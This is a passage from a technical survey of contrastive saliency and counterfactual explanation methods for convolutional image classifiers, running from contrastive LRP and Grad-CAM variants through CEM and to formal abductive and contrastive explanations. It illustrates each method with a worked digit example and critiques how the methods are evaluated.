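*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proves that the difference between two class maps is tied to the prediction in a way that a single class map is not. The paper uses HiResCAM, a method for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse feature maps, for example 7 by 7 cells each. HiResCAM multiplies every value in the stack by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that value, then adds up the products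 in each cell across the stack. If only a linear layer without bias terms follows, the cells of the resulting map add up to the logit.

Their theorem extends Wang and Wang's argument about the middle bar from a single feature to the whole map. One can add any pattern at all to every class's map without changing a probability or the difference between two maps. The differences are also enough to recover the probability of class t:

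pₜ = 1 / Σₛ exp(−Dₜₛ),

where Dₜₛ is the total of t's map minus s's map, and Dₜₜ is zero. The theorem is about cells, however. Each cell draws on a large area of the image, so a zero in one cell doesn't mean that the pixels beneath it have no effect.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, used subtraction to repair LRP. They found that LRP maps of ImageNet photographs barely depend on the class. On three networks, the maps for the three most probable classes looked almost identical, and so did a map for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. They attribute this to relevance flowing back only through neurons that were active and, in the pooling layers, through the positions that held the largest value in each small area. The image determines both, whichever class the user asks about.

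Contrastive LRP sends a class's logit back through the network twice. The first pass starts from the class, say "zebra", and gives the ordinary LRP map R. The second starts from an artificial opposite, "not zebra", and gives a map R′. Gu and colleagues build the opposite either by dividing the zebra's score equally among all the other classes or by flipping the signs of the weights that lead into the zebra neuron. The final map is max(0, R − R′).

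LRP conserves relevance, so R and R′ have the same total and R − R′ adds up to zero before the clipping. That total is the same whether the score for 8 is slightly or far above the score for 3. A difference of integrated gradients maps instead adds up to the change in the gap between the two scores, measured from the baseline to the image. Clipping R − R′ also removes every pixel that counts against the class.

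In photographs containing both zebras and elephants, LRP marked both animals whichever label it was explaining, while contrastive LRP marked only the animal named by the label. Gu and colleagues also covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around each map's highest point and recorded how far the class's activation fell. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.16 for LRP and 0.20 to 0.21 for the two contrastive versions. On VGG16, it was 0.37 for LRP and 0.38 to 0.39 for the contrastive versions, but 0.45 for guided backpropagation, which is not contrastive. The test measures one class's activation, not its margin over other classes, so it cannot show that the patch separated the class from its rivals. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar, which is a serious limitation for a question like "why 8 rather than 3?"

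Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to dividing the penalty equally, because many irrelevant classes can together cancel a feature that supports the target. Their version penalizes each rival class in proportion to that class's probability. On a photograph labelled "spider web", this removed almost all of the spider from the map. The method did poorly when the object filled the picture or took up very little of it.

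### Explaining the probability instead of the logit

Iwana and colleagues took their penalties from the derivatives of the softmax function. Wang and Wang show that, because of those derivatives, a gradient map of a class's probability is already contrastive.

The derivation is short. For a class t with logit zₜ,

log pₜ = zₜ − log Σₛ exp(zₛ).

Raising zₜ by a small amount raises log pₜ by 1 − pₜ times that amount. Raising a rival's logit zₛ lowers log pₜ by pₛ times that amount. A small change in pₜ equals pₜ times the change in its logarithm, so

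∂pₜ/∂zₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) and ∂pₜ/∂zₛ = −pₜpₛ.

The logits in turn depend on the pixels. If ∇ stands for the gradient over all pixels, the chain rule gives

∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) × [∇zₜ − Σ (pₛ / (1 − pₜ)) ∇zₛ],

where the sum runs over all classes except t. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − pₜ, so their weights add up to one, and the brackets contain the gradient of t's logit minus a weighted average of the other logits' gradients. If a network gives an image a 90 percent chance of being an 8 and an 8 percent chance of being a 3, the 3 gets a weight of 0.8 and the other eight digits share the remaining 0.2.

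The factor in front of the brackets is the same for every pixel, so it changes the scale of the map but not its pattern. The expression in the brackets is also the gradient of the log-odds of class t against all the others together. Prediction difference analysis measures how these log-odds change when it replaces patches of the image.

The equivalence is exact for plain gradients, gradient times input, and Grad-CAM without its final step of setting negative values to zero. It is less exact for integrated gradients because the probabilities, and therefore the weights, change as the digit fades in from black.

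To test the idea, Wang and Wang fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and chose images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They made an ordinary Grad-CAM map and a contrastive one for each of the top two classes. They kept only the regions with positive values, or only those with negative values, and blurred the rest. The score is a class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in 2025, blurring equally large areas for both kinds of map.

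| Class and regions kept | Ordinary, 2022 | Contrastive, 2022 | Ordinary, 2025 | Contrastive, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, whole image | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Top class, positive regions | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative regions | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, whole image | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Second class, positive regions | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
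| Second class, negative regions | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The ordinary map did worst on the second class. In the 2022 test, keeping only the regions it marked as evidence against that class raised the class's share from 0.290 to 0.418, slightly more than keeping only the regions it marked as evidence for the class. The contrastive map separated the two kinds of region clearly. Wang and Wang found the same pattern with photographs of aircraft, food, flowers and cars, and when they filled the removed regions with zeros or average colours instead of blurring them.

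The reproduction confirmed these results but found problems in how Wang and Wang had reported their work. One equation was wrong, the limit on pixel changes in another experiment was three times the published value, and the paper did not mention that the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values.

A more basic criticism is that every result is scored with class probabilities. Eriksson and colleagues consider it obvious that a map derived from the probability will beat one derived from the logit on such a test. This is mostly right, but the outcome was not guaranteed, because blurring half a photograph is a far larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes. How two classes split their combined probability also depends only on the difference between their logits. The test therefore suits someone who wants to know what separates the two birds, but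 it cannot show that contrastive maps are better explanations in general. Elisha and colleagues have since proposed metrics for contrastive maps, though these also use softmax probabilities.

Contrast made much less difference when one class dominated. On images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions gave the top class a share of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Keeping the negative regions gave it 0.442 and 0.351. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the rivals in such images are all about equally unlikely, so their maps largely cancel in the weighted average. High confidence alone does not cause this, because the weights depend only on how the rivals compare with one another. For example, a network can assign a probability of 0.98 to an 8 and still give nearly all the rival weight to the 3.

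### Aiming at a named foil

The softmax sets the weights automatically, which is inconvenient for someone who wants to ask about a particular foil. Prabhushankar and colleagues let the user choose the foil, Q. They run the image through the network and compute the cross-entropy loss, −log p(Q), as if Q were the correct label. Reducing this loss in training would teach the network that the image shows a Q. They backpropagate the loss to the last convolutional layer, average its gradient over each feature map, and use the averages as the weights in Grad-CAM.

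The formula for log pₜ shows how this relates to the margin. The gradient of the loss is

Σₛ pₛ∇zₛ − ∇z(Q).

When the network assigns the fact P a probability close to 1, the sum is close to ∇z(P), so the whole expression is close to ∇z(P) − ∇z(Q), the gradient of the margin. If the probability of P is lower, other classes contribute to the sum in proportion to their probabilities.

Prabhushankar and colleagues also tried using the predicted class as the foil. The formula then gives the weighted contrast from the previous section with its sign reversed, so the map should show what favours the other classes. In a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network labelled "bull-mastiff", the map highlighted the cat.

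The same method marked the missing lower part of the arrow on a "no right turn" sign. Gradient times input with a black reference cannot mark a black pixel, but Grad-CAM can mark blank areas because it multiplies gradients by internal activations, which need not be zero there. Prabhushankar and colleagues supported their method only with example images and did not measure whether the marked regions affect the margin.

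### How the choice of foil changes the map

The four-part digit shows how much the map depends on the foil. Suppose the classifier has a third class, 0, with weights of 2 for the right arcs, 2 for the left arcs and −3 for the middle bar. The logits are then 6 for the 8, 2 for the 3 and 1 for the 0. A softmax over the two rivals' logits gives weights of 0.73 for the 3 and 0.27 for the 0. The extra stroke is blank, so it contributes zero in every case.

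| Foil | Right arcs | Left arcs | Middle bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the runner-up) | −1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average of 3 and 0 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 0, weighted by softmax | −0.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.3 |

The middle bar is the main reason the image is an 8 rather than a 0, but it contributes nothing when the foil is a 3. Each of the two pooled maps mixes these two contrasts and shows neither exactly.

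When the foil is the runner-up, the maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other and contain nothing about the third class. In an example from Wang and Wang, a bird's head supported both the first and third most probable species, but the third more strongly, and only the weighted map showed this. With an unweighted average of all 199 rival species, most of their differences cancel, and the map looks almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM.

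*DiffGradCAM* counts that resemblance as an advantage. It mainly addresses deliberate manipulation, in which someone fine-tunes a network so that its heatmaps highlight the image's borders while its accuracy stays the same. The version that subtracts the average rival logit matched Grad-CAM on normal ImageNet networks and resisted the manipulation better. The paper also argues that the largest of many rival logits varies a lot from image to image, which makes the maps noisy, and it recommends the average when there are many classes. But a map that matches Grad-CAM's explains no better than Grad-CAM's why the answer was not a particular rival. Wang and Wang's objection to the average seems stronger for that question. Another version in *DiffGradCAM*, which subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rivals' logits, has the same gradient as the weighted contrast.

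The most useful foil is not always the class with the next-highest probability or rank. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph with a cello on one side and a guitar on the other. A ResNet50 gave probabilities of 0.839 to cello, 0.081 to acoustic guitar, 0.036 to banjo, 0.021 to violin and 0.008 to electric guitar. Contrasting cello with acoustic guitar, the runner-up, mostly shows where the cello is. Violin ranks only fourth, but it is a more useful foil because it is a competing label for the same object.

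Contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX) first finds which classes the network confuses. It runs the network on the training images, lists the top labels for each image, and groups labels that often appear in the same list. For a new image, it sorts the top classes into these groups and makes maps in two stages. The first stage finds the object by subtracting the map of all other groups from the map of each group, treating a group as a single class with the logit log Σ exp(z). The second stage works only within the region found by the first, and subtracts the map of the other classes in the group from the map of each class. Both stages set negative values to zero.

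In the example, the first stage separated cello and violin from the guitars and the banjo. The second stage marked the bottom of the instrument's body as evidence for cello over violin, and the middle of the strings as evidence for violin over cello. Classes that look different can also be grouped together, as the network's labels "mouse" and "computer keyboard" were, because the two objects often appear in the same photographs.

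Xie and colleagues tested the maps on 60 postgraduates from a machine learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates without that training. Each participant had to match two heatmaps to two easily confused labels. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The postgraduates were right 45 percent of the time with ordinary maps, 57 percent with SCOUT, an earlier contrastive method, and 83 percent with CWOX. The undergraduates scored 40, 51 and 75 percent. This is good evidence that people can match CWOX maps to the right class. It is weaker evidence that the maps show what the network used, because a map may fit people's idea of a cello without doing so.

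A related method, *CASE* (2025), subtracts the parts of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network often confuses it with. Visser and colleagues score visual concepts by applying integrated gradients to the margin, starting from a reference in which every concept is absent. Across 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the margin more than removing random concepts did. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because the concepts only approximate the network's internal values.

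The foil can also be a set of images. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the network's internal features for one image with the average features of a reference set, giving less weight to features that vary a lot within that set. For a handwritten 9 compared with a set of 0s, the map highlights the lower part of the 9. For misread 0s compared with ordinary 0s, the maps highlight breaks in the loop and stray marks. The calculation doesn't use the class scores, so the maps show how an image's features differ from those of the reference set, which may not be why the network gave the image its label.

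The user's purpose often determines which class to use as the foil. When the network misclassifies an image, the obvious foil is the correct class, even if the network gave it a tiny probability.

### Pushing the image towards the foil

All the methods so far except *DiffCAM* start from the scores that the network gives to the original image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, change the image instead. For "why P rather than Q?", their method looks for a small change that minimises

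z(P)² − z(Q)² + γ × (mean squared change in the other logits),

where γ sets how strongly the method protects the other classes. This should lower the logit of P, raise that of Q, and leave the rest alone. Because the formula squares the logits, it rewards a large negative value for Q as much as a large positive one, so it works as intended only if Q's logit starts out positive.

The method then makes Grad-CAM maps for Q on both the original and the altered image, keeping negative values. Places where the altered image scores higher form the negative map, which shows features that gained importance for Q, and places where the original scores higher form the positive map. To reduce noise, the method averages over five altered images and five slightly noisy copies of the original. The method takes about 4.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.9 for Prabhushankar and colleagues' method.

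For the question "why flamingo rather than spoonbill?", the negative map marked the head and the positive map marked the body. Wang and colleagues describe the body as common to both birds. If so, the body is no better a reason for "flamingo rather than spoonbill" than the heat was for Elizabeth's opening the door, and the negative map is more informative in this example.

The researchers also ran a user study with 100 engineering students at their university. Each student worked through ten sets of questions about ImageNet photographs, first guessing which classes the network might choose. The students then saw the network's answer with three explanations: the method's contrastive maps, a Grad-CAM map, and a map from I-GOS, a method that searches for the most influential pixels. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The mean was 4.34 for the contrastive maps, 4.02 for Grad-CAM and 2.93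 for I-GOS. The contrastive maps scored significantly higher than each of the other two in statistical tests. At the end, 92 percent said the contrastive explanation had improved their confidence in the model.

The advantage over Grad-CAM is only about a third of a point. The students rated how convincing the maps were, and unlike answers to the matching task in Xie and colleagues' study, their ratings could not be checked against a right answer. A persuasive but wrong map could therefore have scored just as well.

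## Which pixels are enough, and which missing pixels would change the answer?

An attribution map divides a score among pixels, but it doesn't show which pixels would be enough for the label on their own. With a black reference, it also assigns zero to every blank pixel. Another approach is to decide what a mask must do, such as keep or change the label, and then search for the smallest mask that does it.

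### Deletion and preservation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up two such searches for photographs. Their mask m gives each pixel a value from 1 (keep) to 0 (remove). Removing a pixel means replacing it with a constant colour, with noise, or with a blurred version of its surroundings. If f(m) is the probability of the class after the removal, the deletion search minimises

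λ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + f(m),

and the preservation search minimises

λ Σ mᵢ − f(m).

The first searches for a small region whose removal sharply lowers the score, and the second for a small region that is enough by itself to preserve the score. The number λ sets the penalty for each pixel in the region.

The two masks can differ in size. For the function min(1, i₁ + i₂) at (1, 1), either input alone preserves the output, but both must be deleted to bring it to zero. For min(i₁, i₂), both inputs are needed to preserve the output, but deleting either one brings it to zero. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion masks are generally sparser, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than preserving it. In that respect, photographs seem to behave more like min(i₁, i₂).

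Fong and Vedaldi also found that the search exploits any weakness the network has, a problem that affects every method in this section. For a photograph of a cup, it produced a mask with intricate swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Both masks lowered the score without showing what the network normally relies on. Fong and Vedaldi made such masks harder to produce by shifting the mask slightly at random during the search, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and learning a coarse mask and then enlarging it. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) keeps the smoothness but drops λ. It finds the best mask of each given area, then picks the smallest area whose mask reaches a chosen score.

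### The two objectives of CEM

Unlike those two searches, the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), introduced by Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *Explanations based on the Missing*, also looks for places where extra ink would change a digit's label. It finds a pertinent positive, a small part of the digit that gets the same label with everything else blank, and a pertinent negative, a small addition that changes the label. The terms come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu and not pneumonia. The three symptoms fit both diseases, so the diagnosis depends on the two that are missing.

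For the pertinent negative, let x be the image, t its label, and δ the ink to add. CEM minimises

c × max(zₜ(x + δ) − max zᵢ(x + δ), −κ) + β Σ |δⱼ| + Σ δⱼ² + γ × ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖²,

where the inner maximum runs over all classes i other than t.

The first term is a hinge loss on the margin between the original label's score and the highest score among the other labels, measured on the altered image. Reducing the margin lowers this term until another label leads by κ, the confidence parameter, after which the term stays constant. The weight c sets how much changing the label matters compared with keeping the change to the image small.

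In the four-part example, adding the extra stroke at strength s changes the margin from 4 to 4 − 5s. With κ = 0, the search can stop at s = 0.8, where the 8 and the 3 are tied. With κ = 1, it must add the full stroke (s = 1). In both cases, the extra stroke is the pertinent negative because it is the only blank part.

The next two terms, together called an elastic net, keep the change small. The sum of absolute values drives many of the changes to exactly zero. The sum of squares penalises large changes to individual pixels. Changing one pixel by 0.8 gives the same absolute sum as changing four pixels by 0.2 each, but the sum of squares is 0.64 for the single pixel and 0.16 for the four. The squared term therefore favours spreading the change over more pixels, which tends to make the mask less compact.

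The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a second network that compresses and reconstructs images. Because Dhurandhar and colleagues trained theirs on digits, it should reconstruct digit-like images well and other images badly. The term penalises the reconstruction error, which steers the search towards images that look like digits.

For the pertinent positive, δ is the ink that stays, and CEM minimises

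c × max(max zᵢ(δ) − zₜ(δ), −κ) + β Σ |δⱼ| + Σ δⱼ² + γ × ‖δ − AE(δ)‖².

The hinge term is now lower when the original label leads. In the example, the left arcs alone give logits of 3 for the 8 and −2 for the 3, so they are a pertinent positive. The model would classify the right arcs alone as a 3, and the middle bar alone would give a tie. A pertinent positive may keep only part of a pixel's brightness. With κ = 4, the left arcs are enough at 80 percent brightness.

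Unlike a contrastive map, CEM doesn't let the user choose the foil, and its pertinent negatives can only add ink. Its hinge loss uses whichever rival class is strongest on the altered image. A handwritten 8 usually turns into a 3 by losing its left side, so for the question "why 8 rather than 3?" CEM may well produce a contrast with a different digit. In Dhurandhar and colleagues' examples, a short line at the top turns a 3 into a 5, and an added loop turns a 1 into a 6.

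A pertinent negative also differs from a pixel with a negative score. Dhurandhar and colleagues stress that negatively relevant pixels count against the label, while pertinent positives and pertinent negatives both support it. In the invented 8, with the 3 as the foil, the right arcs are negatively relevant and the missing stroke is a pertinent negative.

They argue that someone who asks why an image got its label wants the evidence for that label, and that the evidence against it is secondary. This seems less convincing when the person doubts the label or has a rival label in mind. The right arcs are part of the answer to "why 8 rather than 3?", but neither of CEM's two masks includes them.

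### The solver and its settings

CEM solves both problems with a projected version of FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent handles the sum of absolute values poorly because it has a kink at zero, so FISTA treats that term separately. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the other terms, then moves every value towards zero by β and sets any value within β of zero to exactly zero. With β = 0.1, a change of 0.25 becomes 0.15 and a change of 0.07 becomes 0. The projection then clips the values to the allowed range, which prevents a pertinent negative from removing ink. A momentum term carries part of each step into the next.

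On MNIST, Dhurandhar and colleagues explained a convolutional network that was 99.4 percent accurate, using its logits as the scores. They set β to 0.1 and γ to 100, or γ to 0 to leave out the autoencoder. The weight c started at 0.1. If 1,000 iterations failed to produce the required label, the program multiplied c by ten; otherwise, it adjusted c by averaging. After nine rounds, it returned the perturbation with the smallest elastic net penalty among those that produced the required label. They give no value for κ.

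*Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to MNIST*, a worked example from the open-source library Alibi, uses the same β and γ with κ = 0. Its pertinent negative changes the network's label from 4 to 9, and the network still labels its pertinent positive a 4. With κ = 0, however, the new label only has to score slightly higher than the original.

### What the 100 percent figure checks

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method by feeding its outputs back into the classifiers. On digits, company invoices and brain scans, every pertinent positive kept the original label and every pertinent negative changed it. They conclude that people can trust the method to produce highly informative explanations.

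The 100 percent figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the solver accepts only perturbations that already have the required effect. Any method that kept trying until the label came out right would score the same, however odd its masks looked. The figure does show that the search succeeded on every input tested, which is useful to know because it could have failed.

The check also can't show that the masks are as small as possible. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, point out that CEM has no theoretical guarantees and that its results can depend heavily on the penalty terms. For a linear classifier with two classes, they show how to find a smallest set of unaltered features exactly. They sort the features by their contribution to the margin and add them from the top until the total favours the label. In the four-part example the sorted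 contributions are 5, 0, 0 and −1, so the left arcs are enough. The smallest pertinent positive for such a classifier is therefore the top of the contrastive map, but this shortcut doesn't work for a neural network.

The smallest pertinent positive can be empty, because a classifier has to give a blank image some label, and any digit that shares that label needs no pixels to get it. Artelt and Hammer computed the sparsest pertinent positives for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits and found that they often contained very few pixels or none. They call these results "by no way plausible" and suggest giving only the pertinent negative when the pertinent positive is empty. They also restricted the search to images that are likely under a statistical model of the training data, which produced more plausible digits.

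### Is a minimal change just an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. CEM finds pertinent negatives with almost the same calculation that produces adversarial examples. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as adapting attack methods to explanation. They point out that an attack may both add and remove ink, while a pertinent negative can only add it and a pertinent positive can only remove it. This restriction is a weak safeguard, because a faint scatter of grey over the background also counts as adding ink.

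The autoencoder penalty is a stronger constraint, but it does not ensure that the altered image looks like its new class. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) used a loss with CEM's terms, including the autoencoder, to alter a 5 until the network labelled it a 3. The result still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder's reconstruction was also closer to a 5. The penalty had worked as designed, because it measures only whether the image resembles some digit.

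Their remedy is to add a prototype for each class. They encode training images with the first half of the autoencoder and average the codes of the images in each class that lie nearest to the original. The search then adds a penalty

θ × ‖ENC(x + δ) − prototype‖²,

which pulls the altered image's code towards the nearest prototype of another class. With this term, the search turned a 5 into a recognisable 6, although it had to change more pixels. Van Looveren and Klaise say there is often such a trade-off between a sparse change and one that a person can interpret.

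The improvement may not be reliable. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) compared the prototype method with a plain gradient search and a method based on a generative model. They found that the prototype method's images usually looked no better than the plain search's, and that tiny, adversarial-like changes score well on several popular measures of quality. The percentage of images that change label, which is half of CEM's 100 percent check, does not measure whether the changes are realistic or small.

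Hvilshøj and colleagues propose checking whether a second classifier, which they call an oracle, also gives the changed image the new label. They reason that an adversarial change tends to work only on the network it was made for, while a real stroke should change the label on both. In their experiments, realistic changes scored better with the oracle. However, they warn that some attacks may fool both networks, and that the score may reflect the oracle more than the classifier under study.

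Whether a meaningless change makes a bad explanation depends on what the person wants to know. If a faint scatter of grey changes the classifier's answer from 8 to 3, that matters to anyone worried about its robustness. Fong and Vedaldi similarly concede that their swirls explain part of the network's behaviour, but they want to describe how it behaves under normal conditions.

Making the masks look sensible can also add pixels the classifier doesn't need. On MNIST, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the pertinent positives made with the autoencoder contained all the pixels of those made without it, plus more. One digit labelled 2 got a thicker tail and a longer curve. The classifier was equally confident either way. The extra pixels make the mask easier to read, but they reflect what digits look like more than what the classifier requires.

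### Adding things to a colour photograph

On MNIST, adding means brightening a black pixel. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains why this definition fails for colour photographs. No colour stands for "nothing there", and brightening a dark object on a light background can make the object disappear, though the method would count that as an addition.

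Their version of CEM adds concepts instead of brightness. For photographs of faces, they trained classifiers for 11 attributes, such as makeup, bangs and high cheekbones. They then searched the images that a generative network can produce, using its internal code for each face. The search penalises lowering any attribute below its original level, favours as few additions as possible, and keeps the new face close to the original. Skin lesions have no attribute labels, so for these they used features that a generative network had learned by itself, such as size, roundness and darkness.

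The resulting pertinent negative is a new image with a short description. In one example, the network classified a lesion as a melanoma because it was not rounder. If it had been, the network would have called it a nevus, an ordinary mole. This fits with melanomas tending to be asymmetrical. The network classified one face as "not smiling" because it lacked high cheekbones. Other explanations relied on an "oval face", but the classifier for that attribute was right on only 63.7 percent of test images, so it is unclear what the search added to those images. The search is also penalized for removing things but not prevented from doing so, and in one example it removed a woman's bangs.

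The pertinent positives are still masks, made of superpixels. Luss and colleagues report that these masks kept the label for 100 percent of the faces, compared with 30 percent for both LIME and Grad-CAM. But their method keeps adding superpixels until the label returns, and they didn't do the same for the other two. Their method used an average of 16 superpixels, while Grad-CAM used 17.6 and LIME 75.1. A fairer test would add superpixels in the order each method ranks them and count how many it took to recover the label.

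Another of their measures comes closer to this. They add the superpixels one at a time and check whether confidence rises as it should, with −1 as a perfect score. On faces, their method scored −0.742, LIME 0.035 and Grad-CAM 0.266. On skin lesions, LIME scored −0.986, slightly better than their method's −0.976.

Luss and colleagues also asked 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk how useful they found the explanations of faces. The contrastive explanations had a slight advantage, which came from the pertinent negatives. People rated the pertinent positives about as useful as Grad-CAM. But the pertinent negatives described the change in words, while the other explanations were pictures that people had to interpret. The study therefore can't show whether the advantage came from the contrast or from the use of words.

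### Masks of one or two percent

Recent methods use the preservation search again and find much smaller masks. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a small network from scratch for each image, which takes seconds and produces a mask of zeros and ones. The training loss favours masks that keep the label the same and keep the probabilities for all classes and the activity in the classifier's internal layers close to those for the original image. Other terms penalise the mask's area, values between 0 and 1, and isolated specks. A final term penalises a change of label when the removed area is filled with random noise.

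Suhail and colleagues' masks left only about 1 to 2 percent of the pixels active on MNIST, or roughly 8 to 16 of the 784, and the classifier kept its label and confidence. They compare these masks with abductive explanations, which are sets of pixels that provably fix the label whatever values the other pixels take within an allowed range. The abductive explanations covered large parts of each digit, and Suhail and colleagues call their own masks "sharper" and "more faithful".

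An abductive explanation must preserve the classifier's prediction whatever values the other pixels take, whereas an EXP-CAM mask only has to preserve it when those pixels are black or filled with sampled noise. The weaker requirement needs fewer pixels, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. Suhail and colleagues leave formal guarantees that their masks are minimal to future work.

In photographs, the masked image often got a much higher score than the original. For one dog, keeping about 5 percent of the pixels raised the network's confidence in the breed from 0.26 to 0.53. For a picture of apples, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.62. Suhail and colleagues attribute the dog's higher score to the removal of irrelevant background. They may be right, but a few patches on black are also unlike any of the network's training images, so its confidence in them may mean little. The masks were more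 informative when they exposed a mistake. When the network labelled a wooden toilet seat a paintbrush, the mask covered the decorative print on the seat.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, examine what the removed area contributes. Their method, SEAMS, optimises a soft mask so that a chosen output, such as the probability of one class, stays close to its original value. It fills the rest of the picture with a mix of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted one, and a penalty keeps the mask small. They tested it on ImageNet photographs and on images of premature babies' retinas. On a sample of ten ImageNet photographs, the masks that preserved class probability kept on average 1.7 percent of the image for one network and 1.2 percent for another.

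The first network gave the original class an average probability of 0.934 with the blurred copy as the fill, and 0.682 when Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the blur with plain grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability fell from 1.000 to 0.261. The marked pixels had not been enough by themselves, because the network was also using the colours and rough shapes that survive blurring. Trędowicz and colleagues say users should regard such a mask as sufficient only together with its fill. The same caution applies to digits, where a black background also shows where there are no strokes.

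A sufficient mask is also rarely the only one. In photographs with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few and drop the rest, although the others may have supported the label just as well. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting points, the masks for class probability overlapped by about 0.6 on average, where 1 means identical. Masks for two different networks overlapped by only 0.13. This suggests that the masks depend on the network, but that each shows one sufficient set of pixels rather than everything the network used.

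Small masks should also be compared with random ones. In another test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of pixels and estimated the rest from their neighbours. The average probability of the class was 58.8 percent with SEAMS, 28.3 percent with integrated gradients, and 51.6 percent with pixels chosen at random. Random pixels do well because they are spread evenly, which makes the picture easy to reconstruct, but they still reached most of the SEAMS score without any information about which pixels mattered. A similar control for MNIST would be to keep 8 to 16 random pixels from each digit's strokes and measure how often the classifier still gives the same label.

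Researchers also disagree about what a very small mask shows about the classifier. Suhail and colleagues present it as a concise account of the decisive strokes. Luss and colleagues regard a very small pertinent positive as a possible sign of a problem with the classifier. In their skin lesion data, a single superpixel was enough for the label "nevus", which they attribute to the dataset's heavy bias towards that class. If a dozen pixels are enough for the classifier to label an image 8 with high confidence, it may be using what distinguishes an 8, or it may give that label to many images that no person would call a digit.

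## Can a set of pixels be proved to settle the classification?

The 8 to 16 pixels in an EXP-CAM mask keep a digit's label when the other pixels are black or contain sampled noise. The other pixels can be filled in far too many ways to test them all. Formal explanation methods use a proof to show that the label stays the same for every possible fill. Their tools come from neural network verification, a field that tries to prove that small disturbances to an input cannot change a network's output.

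### Sets that guarantee a label and sets that can change it

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, give the two main definitions side by side. Suppose a classifier M gives an image v the label c. An abductive explanation is a set X of pixels whose values guarantee the label:

for every image x, if xⱼ = vⱼ for all pixels j in X, then M(x) = c.

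A formal contrastive explanation is a set Y of pixels that can change the label while all the others stay as they are:

for some image x, xⱼ = vⱼ for all pixels j outside Y, and M(x) ≠ c.

Both sets must also be minimal, which means that no smaller set inside them has the same property.

Suppose each part of the four-part digit can be either 0 or 1. As before, removing the left arcs or adding the extra stroke changes the label to 3, so {left arcs} and {extra stroke} are contrastive explanations. They are the only ones, because changing the right arcs and the bar never brings the margin below 4.

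The only abductive explanation is {left arcs, extra stroke}. If the left arcs stay present and the stroke stays absent, the margin is at least 4 whatever else changes. The left arcs alone do not guarantee an 8, because adding the stroke lowers the margin to 0 or −1. The left arcs were a pertinent positive only because everything else was blank, including the place where the stroke could go. The abductive explanation includes that blank place, which an attribution map with a black reference would score as zero.

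The abductive explanations of an image are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, meaning the minimal sets that contain at least one pixel from each. The reverse also holds. If a set X contains no pixel from some contrastive explanation, all the pixels in that explanation are free to change, and changing them can change the label, so fixing X does not guarantee the label. If X contains a pixel from every contrastive explanation, the pixels outside X include no complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot change the label.

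A contrastive explanation can also be larger than an abductive one. If either of two strokes is enough for the label and the image has both, each stroke is an abductive explanation by itself, and the only contrastive explanation contains both strokes.

Canizales and colleagues use this duality in an algorithm that lists all explanations of both kinds. They apply it to visual concepts such as "harbour" because single pixels mean little to people and proofs about pixels take a lot of computation.

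The word "contrastive" is a little too strong here. Any label other than c satisfies the condition M(x) ≠ c, so with ten digits the definition covers "why 8 rather than something else?" but not "why 8 rather than 3?"

### How far may the other pixels move?

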